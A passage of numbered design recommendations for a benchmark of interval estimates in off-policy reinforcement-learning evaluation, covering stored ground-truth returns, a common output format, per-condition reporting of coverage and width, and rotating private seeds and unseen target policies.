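5. **Stored ground truth.** Calculate values exactly where possible. Elsewhere, simulate at least 100 times as many episodes as the largest ESS in the test, and publish every return along with the discount, time limit and software versions. The individual returns would let others test intervals for quantiles or for the worst outcomes without new simulations.

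6. **A common output.** Give each method one dataset, one target policy and the nominal levels 80%, 90% and 95%. It must return a lower and an upper end for each level or decline to answer, and it may not use the simulator.

7. **Coverage and width together.** For every combination of overlap and sample size, report interval coverage with its own error bar, misses on each side, the answer rate, and the median and 90th percentile of the width. Pooled figures are not enough. A method with coverage of 98%, 96% and 76% at three levels of overlap averages a respectable 90%. To make widths comparable between tasks, divide them by the width of an ordinary interval from the same number of episodes under the target policy. For resampled episodes in the cliff-walking test with 50 trajectories, this ratio would have been over 90.

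Researchers could develop their methods on public seeds, and the organizers could score those methods on private seeds that they replace after each round. Each round would also need target policies that nobody has seen, because the true values of the old policies stay the same and a method could learn to place its intervals around them.
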